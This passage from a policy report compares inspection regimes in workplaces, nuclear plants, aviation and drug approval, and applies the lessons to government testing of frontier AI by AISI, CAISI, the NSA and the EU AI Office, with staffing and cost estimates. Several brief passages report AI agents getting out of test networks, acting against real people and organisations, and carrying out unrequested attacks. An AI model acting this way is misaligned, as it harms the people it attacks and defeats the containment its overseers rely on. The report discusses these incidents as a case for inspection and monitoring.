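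Passing a test under these limits may still be enough to justify releasing a model that stays on its developer's servers, but it is a poor basis for publishing the weights, since anyone could then spend longer on the model than the testers did.

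## What inspection has achieved in other industries

Inspection can be useful even if tests miss some dangers. Safety inspectors see only a small part of what happens in a factory, yet governments have sent them in for more than a century. It is hard to establish whether their visits reduce harm, because regulators tend to visit the most dangerous workplaces, so inspected workplaces often have more accidents than others. Accidents also tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without a visit, which can make inspections look effective. A few regulators have chosen some of the workplaces they inspect at random, which allows a fairer comparison.

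### Random visits in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency inspected randomly chosen businesses in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these businesses with 409 that the agency could have chosen but did not, matched by industry, region and number of employees. The study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than companies' own safety logs, because inspectors often make companies keep better logs, which can raise the number of recorded injuries even if the workplace has become safer.

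Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected businesses compared with the others (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 per cent). The cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee that the fall in injuries seemed to last at least five years. He estimated very roughly that each inspection saved $230,000 in medical costs and lost production and earnings over that time.

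The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment. Employment was 2.7 per cent higher at the inspected businesses, with a confidence interval from a 0.5 per cent fall to a 5.8 per cent rise, so large job losses are unlikely. The estimate for sales was less precise, with an interval from an 8.4 per cent fall to an 8.8 per cent rise. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected businesses had closed, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others.

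A Department of Labor review rates this evidence as "moderate". The agency chose the inspected businesses at random, but the researchers did not know exactly which other businesses had been eligible for selection, so they had to pick the comparison group themselves.

A later study of a federal programme, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), did not have this problem. It found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 per cent. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports a smaller effect in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Its report follows the analysis that the researchers had planned in advance, which covered 13,251 workplaces and a slightly shorter period. In that analysis, an inspection cut injuries by about 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries, and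 the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the gap is probably due to later inspections at 24 per cent of the workplaces that the lottery had not selected, which the planned analysis did not adjust for. An inspection cost the government about $3,400, or about $1,400 per injury prevented on the higher estimate and $4,250 on the lower one.

*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 studies and found a 25 per cent lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces. The results varied so widely that this average does not reliably predict the effect of any one programme, and most of the studies had no random assignment. The review also found that large penalties and formal orders worked better than small fines. In one study it covers, companies that had broken the rules in one American state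 later broke them less often there but more often in other states. A law that covered only the release of AI models might similarly lead developers to move their riskier work into internal use.

### Extra visits to Indian factories

More inspections do not always improve compliance much. In Gujarat, India, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to double the rate of government inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Because the plants were chosen at random, the regulator could not direct the extra visits to those where it expected violations. Plants that got the extra visits became only slightly more likely to comply with pollution limits.

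According to a 2014 working paper on the same experiment, the regulator cited plants in the extra-visit group more than twice as often as the others. But it did not find more extreme polluters in that group, which the paper defines as plants emitting at least five times the limit. It also did not impose more of the costly penalties, which it largely kept for extreme polluters. A plant moderately over the limit could therefore expect more letters but probably not closure, and had little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

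When the regulator could choose which plants to visit, it concentrated on a few. Half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In the researchers' simulations, visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times more than the same number of random visits would have. That figure depends on their model of how the regulator and the plants behave, since nobody compared chosen and random visits directly. The regulator had poor information about pollution, so its choices could have been better still.

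American evidence also suggests that the choice of targets matters. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the federal programme could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its targets better. California's random inspections may have worked as well as they did partly because the state selected workplaces only from dangerous industries.

A government could inspect every frontier AI developer because there are so few, but it would still have to choose where to look inside each company. An inspector would be more likely to find a break-in by starting with security alerts that staff dismissed than by reading logs at random.

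### Inspectors who work at the reactor

American nuclear inspectors used to travel to power plants from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to GAO's *Is It Working* (1979). After a trial that began in 1974, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started stationing inspectors at the plants permanently. The NRC says each plant now has at least two of these resident inspectors, who visit the control room, read the operators' logbook and watch staff at work. Plants cannot turn inspectors away, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the NRC the power to inspect. The NRC pays the inspectors itself, and its rules bar them from socialising with plant employees.

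NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* claims that resident inspectors have "directly contributed to plant safety". That is plausible but hard to test, because every plant has them, which leaves no comparison group. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, quotes an NRC employee as saying that inspectors had found problems the plants had missed, some of them significant. The employee has an interest in saying so, but two trained people looking every day would very likely find something.

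Stationing inspectors on site does not always prevent serious safety failures. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining still held back the cooling water. The resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had seen signs of the leak but had not understood how serious they were. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down for a check by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had done so in large part to spare the owner money.

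The NRC has since lost some of its strengths. A commissioner told senators in May 2026 that 510 employees, many of them senior experts, had left in 16 months and that the agency had hired only 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Nilsen reports a proposal to cut yearly inspection hours by 40 per cent, though not the hours of resident inspectors. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) reports that the agency is combining its licensing and inspection teams and must decide on new reactors within 18 months. Limits on the fees it can recover enforce the deadline, which gives the agency a financial reason not to spend too long reviewing a difficult design.

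The nearest equivalents in AI are the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host. They would be well placed to notice a problem, but unlike nuclear inspectors, they have no legal right to be there.

### Boeing's staff, acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some of the work of certifying new aircraft to manufacturers, under a programme that Congress mandated, as Good Morning America explains. Some Boeing employees therefore check Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries.

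The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single sensor had given it a false reading.

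After an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation Committee issued a report, written by the Democratic majority's staff, that blamed Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions, Boeing's managers for a lack of transparency and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight" (House Transportation Committee, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The committee found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

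The FAA's failures went beyond delegation. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that the agency tended to side with Boeing over its own experts. The FAA had the power to ground the MAX after the first crash. In December 2018 it estimated that without a fix, the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, two days after China did.

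The Boeing 737 MAX had met the FAA's rules. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe," said Peter DeFazio, chairman of the House Transportation Committee, according to Good Morning America. The committee's report, *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), notes that the MAX was the twelfth version of an aircraft from the 1960s and that Boeing needed only an amended certificate for it. A review of an amended design concentrates on what has changed, and MCAS had looked like a minor change. Reviewers of a retrained AI model would face the same difficulty, since they would have to decide which changes mattered before testing them.

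Flying in the United States had become very safe while the FAA was delegating work in this way, so delegation does not always fail. But it depends on the manufacturer's staff passing on bad news. An AI agency that relied on developers' own evaluations would need a way for the staff who ran those evaluations to report to it without going through their managers.

### Drug approval

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, the company could start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was too weak and kept asking for more. Each request restarted the 60 days. She still had not approved the drug when doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to severe birth defects in late 1961. Thalidomide harmed more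 than 10,000 babies worldwide, but the FDA counted only 17 in the United States. Some of their mothers had taken samples the company had given doctors for supposed trials.

Thalidomide would have gone on sale in the United States if Frances Kelsey, who reviewed it for the Food and Drug Administration, had let a deadline pass. A model could be released in much the same way under the American AI Security Act. In 1962, Congress ended automatic approval for drugs and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

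Making drug companies wait for approval also has drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had more than halved the number of new drugs introduced each year, though later researchers attributed part of the fall to other causes. By the late 1980s, reviews often took more than two years, during which patients had to go without drugs that could have helped them.

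A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees for reviews, and in return the agency agreed to targets for how quickly it would finish them. It hired more reviewers, and the typical review time fell to about a year. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years.

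The deadlines may have made some decisions worse. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, also from 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data.

Fees from drug companies now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. A company can't take its drug to a more lenient agency, and it pays the same fee whatever the verdict, so the fees avoid the worst problem with Gujarat's auditors. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, after the FDA has negotiated the terms with the industry, which gives companies some influence over the agency's work. For the first ten years that it collected fees, the FDA could spend them on reviewing new drugs but not on watching for harm from drugs already on sale. In 1999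 it approved the painkiller Vioxx, which stayed on the market until 2004, when a trial showed that long-term use raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

### Five conditions, applied to AI

Inspection seems to work best when inspectors can measure the hazard, enter the building, and understand what they see, and when they have penalties they are willing to impose and are independent of the company.

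| Condition | Nuclear plants | 737 MAX | New drugs | Frontier AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable hazard | Mostly | Partly: Boeing's tests assumed quick pilots | Yes for common side effects, less so for rare or slow ones | Fairly well for hacking, poorly for biology and unrequested harm |
| Right of entry | Yes | Yes, but the FAA relied on Boeing's staff | Yes, and companies must submit their trial data | No, for testing under Executive Order 14409 |
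| Technical parity with the company | Good, but the NRC is losing senior experts | Weak on MCAS | Good | Uneven |
| Usable penalty | Strong on paper, but the NRC hesitated at Davis-Besse | Strong on paper, but the FAA used it late | Yes: the FDA can refuse approval | None in the order itself |
| Independence | Strict rules for inspectors, but growing political pressure | Weak | Fees set by law, after talks with industry | Doubtful, because the NSA also has a use for hacking tools |

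The Californian researchers could judge inspections by injuries because injuries happen every year. AI inspectors would have to count near misses instead, such as agents that get out of a test network. The incidents of 2026 suggest that there would be enough to count if developers looked for them.

European law goes further than American law on inspectors' right of entry and on penalties. However, the cases of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant and the Boeing 737 MAX suggest that regulators hesitate to use their harshest powers on a company that many people depend on. The European Commission might be slow to recall a model that thousands of hospitals and banks use. A narrower order, such as one to cut off internet access during hacking tests, would cost the developer less, so an inspector would probably be more willing to issue it.

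The thalidomide case suggests that a regulator can partly make up for having less expertise than a company if the company must prove its product is safe. Kelsey did not know more about the drug than the company did, but she could protect the public because the law let her refuse an application that did not prove the drug was safe. Under Gottheimer's bill, by contrast, the NSA would have to find a problem before the deadline, so a lack of expertise would do more damage. Requiring developers to prove safety would shift the burden to them, but it would also let an overcautious agency delay models indefinitely.

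### Standards that do not exist yet

The main objection to these comparisons is that there is no agreed definition of a safe AI model. Nuclear inspectors have extensive rules and inspect machines that change slowly. The average American plant is about 42 years old, according to Nilsen. A frontier developer may replace its best model within months, so a standard might be out of date by the time an agency had written it, and inspectors might end up checking whatever was easiest to measure. The 737 MAX supports this objection, because regulators with mature rules still missed the danger of new software in an old aircraft design.

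But much of an inspector's work doesn't require a definition of a safe model. An inspector can check whether a test network is cut off from the internet, whether anyone follows up security alerts, and whether the company has reported its incidents. A resident inspector at OpenAI could have asked about the agents' messages in May 2026, and again in July before the hacking tests restarted, without an agreed standard. Frequent changes are also less of a problem for an inspector who is there every day than for an agency that reviews each model once.

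The objection is stronger against giving officials the power to block releases. The FDA also has to use judgement, because no single limit separates safe drugs from unsafe ones, but it can compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not. The closest AI equivalent, the trial of beginners in a biology laboratory, was inconclusive, so an official who blocked a model today would often have to rely on a threshold chosen without much evidence.

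Nobody has yet measured whether inspecting AI developers reduces harm. Randomly choosing which of ten companies to inspect would give too small a sample to show an effect, but developers carry out many training runs and tests. An agency could randomly assign live outside monitors to some of these, then compare how often AI agents broke their limits and how quickly staff stopped them with and without a monitor. It would have to search both groups' logs equally thoroughly afterwards. Otherwise, the monitored runs could look worse only because more of their violations were noticed.

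## Whether governments have the staff, money and access to inspect

Four agencies are the main candidates to carry out inspections: AISI in Britain, CAISI and the National Security Agency's AI Security Center in the United States, and the EU AI Office in Brussels. AISI probably has the most experience of testing frontier models, but it cannot make a developer cooperate. The EU AI Office can compel cooperation, but it has had its powers only since August 2026. CAISI has good staff but little money. Very little about the NSA's centre is public.

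### What an inspecting agency needs

A thorough review needs at least three kinds of specialist. Machine-learning engineers get the best performance out of a model and, if they have the weights, retrain it. Security specialists build simulated networks and judge whether an attack that worked on them would work on a real bank. Biologists and chemists can tell whether an answer would help a beginner or only repeats a textbook. A team without biologists could run a set of biology questions but could not interpret the score.

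Developers want to hire the same people and pay them more. The main US federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000 a year, while a researcher at a frontier developer can earn several times that, including shares. Some people will take a pay cut for public service or for the chance to see every company's models, so an agency does not have to match developers' pay, but it has to come close enough that they stay for more than a year.

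Testers also need computing power. AISI lets a model use up to 100 million tokens in one attempt at its simulated network. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each attempt costs up to $1,000, and a serious test takes hundreds of attempts. To retrain a model, the agency needs its own chips or the use of the developer's. If it runs everything on the developer's servers, it may also reveal its questions to the developer, and the test would no longer be secret.

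The agency needs secure buildings because it may hold the weights or a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Classified tests also require staff with security clearances. Besides preventing theft, the agency has to contain the agents it tests, as AISI learned in July 2026 when agents in its tests acted against real people and organisations.

Early access for testers gives a developer time to fix the problems they find. A legal right to information lets a government obtain what no test of the model can reveal, such as logs of internal use or a safety test that the company ran but left out of its report.

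Finally, an inspection agency needs independence and the authority to publish. A minister who wants a popular product launched, or a company punished, has a reason to pressure the testers. Publishing the findings makes this harder, because outsiders can compare them with what the government then does. It also lets other researchers catch mistakes. An agency can withhold the details of a working attack and still publish what it tested, how long it had and what it concluded.

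### AISI: money and staff, but no powers

AISI began in 2023 as a government task force with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on serious threats such as cyberattacks and weapons.

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In a budget memorandum of May 2026, DSIT (2026) planned £60 million for AISI's research and development in 2026–27, which is £9 million, or 13 per cent, less than in the previous year. The department gives the figure as background and not as a firm commitment, so actual spending could differ. In its annual report two months later, DSIT (2026) said AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models.

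Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares the institute with its American counterpart and argues that this money has bought it influence. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that AISI found, and none that the American centre found. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from two reports and the companies chose what to mention in them. The American centre had also found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent a year earlier.

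AISI can test models only if developers agree to share them. The annual report mentions access agreements with the major developers, but AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and giving it that power would take an act of Parliament (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Developers have had good reason to cooperate so far, because they get free, skilled testing and can fix vulnerabilities before an attacker finds them. They have less reason to let AISI investigate something that might embarrass them, such as why staff ignored a security alert.

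### CAISSI: three names in three years

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency with no history of policing companies, founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In August 2024, the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). He also wanted it to defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. These two jobs conflict, because an official who finds a serious fault in an American model gives foreign regulators a reason to act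 against it.

The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, came in 2026, in a year when the centre kept losing its leaders:

- In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him.
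- In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation.
- In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.
- Fall resigned about three months after his appointment. Arvind Raman, who runs the Commerce Department office above the centre, became acting director as well, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*.

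The centre still had no permanent director in early November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Testing continued throughout the vacancy, and Transformer rates the centre's technical staff among the best in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions.

Congress gave the centre $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Associated Press puts this at about an eighth of AISI's budget, which is £60 million, or $80 million at $1.33 to the pound. Transformer says AISI has almost six times as much as the centre, but it also counts half of a $10 million government loan that the centre is spending over two years, which raises the centre's funds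 to about $15 million. The loan will run out, so $10 million is a better guide to how many people the centre can afford to keep.

### The informal line to the White House

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information, described a more formal plan for three senior officials to move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

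Critics fear that officials close to the president could soften a finding that would hurt a friendly company, or play up one about a company he dislikes. The centre's recent history supports them, since the White House had already removed one director and the administration had stopped the reports. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, worries more about secrecy. He told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights aside.

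Others think the centre could gain influence and perhaps money from the move. According to Transformer's account of June 2026, the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government put export controls on them, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the models' capabilities. But the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the tests apparently had little effect on it. Testers who reported to one of those advisers might have had more influence. A White House official gave The Information a similar reason for the move, citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

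Both readings can be true, because an official who listens to the testers can also tell them what to find. The administration could show good faith by letting the centre publish again, which would cost nothing and would not stop anyone from reporting to the White House. According to The Information, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre around April. Kratsios told Congress in July that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", but by November its yearly allocation was still $10 million.

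### The NSA's centre and the EU AI Office

The NSA opened its AI Security Center in September 2023, mainly to protect American AI systems against theft and attack. Biden's 2024 memorandum added classified tests of models' hacking ability to the center's work, and the NSA's director could also assign it the testing under Executive Order 14409. The center's budget and staff size are secret. It presumably has more specialists with security clearances and better intelligence about attackers than the other three bodies, but nobody outside the government can check how many of those specialists know how to test a frontier model.

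The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024 and said the office would employ more than 140 people. Many of its staff are lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and only part of the office works on the safety of frontier models. The office also promotes European AI, so it has a milder form of CAISI's conflict of interest. Its great advantage is its legal right to information.

| What an agency needs | AISI | CAISSI | NSA AI Security Center | EU AI Office |
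|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Over 100 technical staff (July 2026) | Less than a third of AISI's staff, by a press estimate (mid-2026) | Unknown | Over 140 staff of all kinds planned (2024); number of testers unknown |
| Yearly money | £60 million for research and development (2026–27) | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan (2026) | Secret | Unknown |
| Pay | Below industry | Below industry | Unknown | EU civil service scales |
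| Computing power | Use of national AI computers; share unknown | Unknown | Secret | Unknown |
| Secure, cleared facilities | Some; extent unknown | Leads unclassified tests only | Yes | Unknown |
| Access before release | By consent | By consent | By consent | By consent |
| Legal right to information | No | No | None under Executive Order 14409 | Yes, once a model is on the European market |
| Independence | Part of a ministry | Part of a ministry, with an informal line to the White House | Part of the Defense Department, and has a use for hacking tools | Part of the Commission, which also promotes AI |
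| Authority to publish | Yes, and does | Stopped in June 2026 | Tests are classified | Yes, but must protect trade secrets |

None of the four can make a developer hand over a model before release.

### Britain loses early access

A third party can also lead a developer to withhold consent. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from Cairncross's office, and a senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partner countries got the models. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the American official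 added that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

The stated reason makes some sense, because a model that can find flaws in American banks' software is dangerous if a tester loses control of it, and AISI had lost control of agents two months before. But the official's claim about every new model is hard to check. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee that the institute tested OpenAI's Astra before its release, which fits the claim only if American agencies had already finished with Astra.

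De Zoete also acknowledged that AISI had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said this was because only a group of American organisations had the model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, reports that Anthropic declined twice in a month to submit a model. But if the company was following the White House's request, the decision was hardly its own and is weak evidence of whether it would otherwise have cooperated with AISI.

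On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models. The only one he named in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear whether AISI ever got Mythos 5.1.

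Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI got its access back after 17 days. They appear to be counting from Politico's report to the Telegraph's, but AISI was already without Mythos 5.1 earlier in September, so the real gap may have been longer. Even 17 days is more than half of the 30 days that American testers get under Executive Order 14409. If British testers had to wait that long and the developer launched on schedule, customers could have the model before the testers did.

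According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan had lobbied for the reversal and said a recent summit with King Charles III had brought ministers and technology executives together. When asked whether the access would last, he said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A British law could not fully solve this problem. Parliament could forbid the sale of any model that AISI had not tested. But if the American government used export controls to keep a model from British testers, the developer would have to break one country's law or stay out of Britain. If it stayed out, British customers would lose the model, and people abroad could still use it against British hospitals and banks.

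### Who tests for biological risk

In Britain, AISI does this work itself. Its report on AI trends covers chemistry and biology as well as hacking, and its staff spent months attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. In 2025 ministers said AISI would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, whose scientists at Porton Down study chemical and biological weapons. The official count of technical staff does not show how many are biologists.

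CAISI is the main tester in the United States. Its 2025 task list has it lead only unclassified evaluations and work with the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on the rest, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Now that Biden's memorandum no longer applies, it is unclear which of these bodies, if any, runs classified biological tests, so the people who know most about how past weapons programmes failed may never see the models.

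CAISI has stretched its budget by getting companies to write tests. It chose chemistry as the subject of DualChem, and Scale AI built the test under a joint research agreement. Scale told FedScoop that it could "easily" build tests on any other subject the government cared about, with officials interpreting the results. That would help CAISI, which has few biologists. But Meta, which develops frontier models, bought almost half of Scale in 2025, so the government would need to keep the questions from Meta.

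The EU AI Office has also sought outside help in assessing several kinds of risk, including biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total. Contractors can write good tests, but the office's own staff have to understand those tests well enough to defend a decision in court against a company with better-paid experts.

### What ten reviews a year might cost

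None of these bodies publishes the cost of reviewing one model, so this estimate is rough. Suppose an agency reviews ten models a year, and each review takes 12 specialists six weeks, with four weeks for testing and two for preparation and writing up. The reviews would take 720 specialist-weeks a year. If the specialists spend as much time again building new tests, the total is 1,440. At 44 working weeks a year each, the agency would need about 33 specialists.

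Suppose that, for each model, testers run 1,000 long hacking attempts at $1,000 each. They also make 3,000 shorter runs at $100 each to look for rare misbehaviour, since they need about that many for a good chance of seeing something that happens once in 1,000 runs. Retraining the model and attacking its safeguards cost another $200,000. Computing then costs $1.5 million per model.

| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
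|---|---|---|
| 33 specialists | $400,000 each, with benefits and overheads | $13.2 million |
| 17 security, legal and support staff | $200,000 each | $3.4 million |
| Computing | $1.5 million for each of ten models | $15 million |
| Secure buildings and equipment | Fixed | $5 million |
| Biology | One laboratory trial, and question sets from contractors | $4 million |
| Total | | $40.6 million |

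On these assumptions, CAISI's $10 million would pay for about a quarter of the work. AISI's budget would cover it twice, though AISI also funds research unrelated to reviewing particular models.

The total depends most on what counts as a new model. If each of the ten had two large updates a year and the law required a full review of each update, the agency would have to do 30 reviews, which would take 66 specialists and about $84 million. Doubling the specialists' pay would raise the original total less, to about $54 million.

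Developers often launch models within weeks of each other, which could be a bigger problem for the agency than its average yearly workload. Three reviews at once would take 36 specialists, three more than the agency has, and leave nobody to build new tests. The agency would have to hire more people than it usually needs, borrow staff, or do worse reviews at busy times.

The sketch also leaves out internal use. OpenAI's search of its own records costs more than $500,000 a day, so in less than 12 weeks it costs as much as this agency would spend in a year. An inspector could not afford to repeat such a search at every company, so it would have to make each developer pay for the search and then check samples of the work.

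### More money and a place in law

Jay Obernolte's bill to establish CAISSI in law would authorise $20 million a year, about half the cost of the ten reviews. The House science committee approved it unanimously, but it will lapse in January 2027 with the other bills unless it passes first. Obernolte thinks the figure should be closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he withdrew an amendment for that sum because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would need, while Transformer says a House rule capped the figure at $20 million. Even if the bill passed, Congress would have to appropriate the money each year.

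Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thinks $20 million would let the centre do its current work somewhat better. The money would not make anyone take the results seriously. A law listing the centre's duties would help with that, because a president could no longer abolish those duties quietly, and job applicants could expect the centre to still exist in two years. If the law also required the centre to publish a summary of every review, officials could not stop its reports as they did in June.

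Obernolte's bill calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some members of Congress have considered moving it to the Energy, State or Defense departments. The Energy Department has the most to offer, since it runs weapons laboratories and large computers and employs scientists with security clearances. Moving the centre there would also separate it from the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business. But a move would take time and unsettle staff at a centre that has already had enough upheaval.

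Congress could also charge developers for reviews, as it does with drug companies. Fees of $41 million would be a tiny share of the tens of billions of dollars the industry takes in each year. The risk is that developers would then expect a say in how the agency worked.

### Hiring outside the usual rules

Kratsios told Congress that government finds it hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more elsewhere, and he suggested "tours of duty", in which specialists join for a limited time. AISI has nonetheless attracted strong researchers despite paying less than industry, partly through allowances that lift its salaries well above normal civil service levels. In 2025 it advertised salaries of up to about £145,000 for senior researchers.

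A tester on a short government tour who expects to work for OpenAI in 18 months may hesitate to write a harsh report on its newest model. The government could make testers wait a year or two after leaving before joining a company they have reviewed, but then fewer people would apply.

The Burns case also shows how a government can make hiring harder for itself. Most people with the right experience have worked for one of a few developers, so rejecting anyone from a company it dislikes rules out many qualified candidates. After his removal, other candidates may also have seen leaving a well-paid job for the centre as risky.

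### Borrowing experts from research centres

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres to assess models. Besides MIT Lincoln Laboratory, it names centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University, all of which have worked on AI or cybersecurity for the agencies involved in Executive Order 14409. Their staff are not civil servants, so federal pay scales do not limit their salaries in the same way. The government also would not have to wait for a new agency to earn trust.

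This is probably the quickest way to add capacity in the United States. The Federation accepts that involving another organisation would take more time and money. If handing over the model and agreeing on the tests took a week, the assessors would lose almost a quarter of a 30-day review. Federal officials could avoid much of that delay by settling contracts and security arrangements before any model arrived.

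The four centres the Federation names are strongest in software and security, which suits the order's cyber benchmark. For biology, the government could use the Energy Department's national laboratories, most of which have the same legal status as those centres, or the Department of Homeland Security's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. It is harder to say whether any of these laboratories employs enough people who can get the best performance out of a frontier model, so it would make sense to pair their biologists with engineers from CAISSI.

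### Sharing the work with allies

CAISI and AISI have an agreement to share research and testing, and in late 2024 they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. They could divide the work further, for example by having AISI build the simulated networks while American weapons scientists write the nuclear and biological questions. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, makes this easier because the American centre and several others already use it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with similar institutes, most of which could not afford to review every frontier model alone.

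But the allies should not share all their tests. If every government ran the same ones, they would all miss the same dangers, much as OpenAI's own tests missed Astra's unrequested attacks. Two agencies could split the cost of routine tests while each kept some that neither the developer nor the other agency had seen.

Governments that share testing also have to agree on who goes first. If the Americans test a model for 30 days before passing it on, either the British test it after release or the developer waits another month. Testing at the same time would avoid the delay, but American officials would lose the chance to repair their own systems before a foreign agency had the model. A compromise would be to give AISI access after a fixed number of days, perhaps ten, unless American testers had found a specific danger and told their British colleagues what it was. The two governments would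 need to put this in writing before the next disputed model, because in September neither had a rule to cite.

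## Would the power to block a model be used fairly?

Even a well-staffed and well-funded agency could use its powers to punish a company that had annoyed the president, or go easy on one that had pleased him. The best American evidence comes from June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's two newest models off the market. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which keeps testing voluntary.

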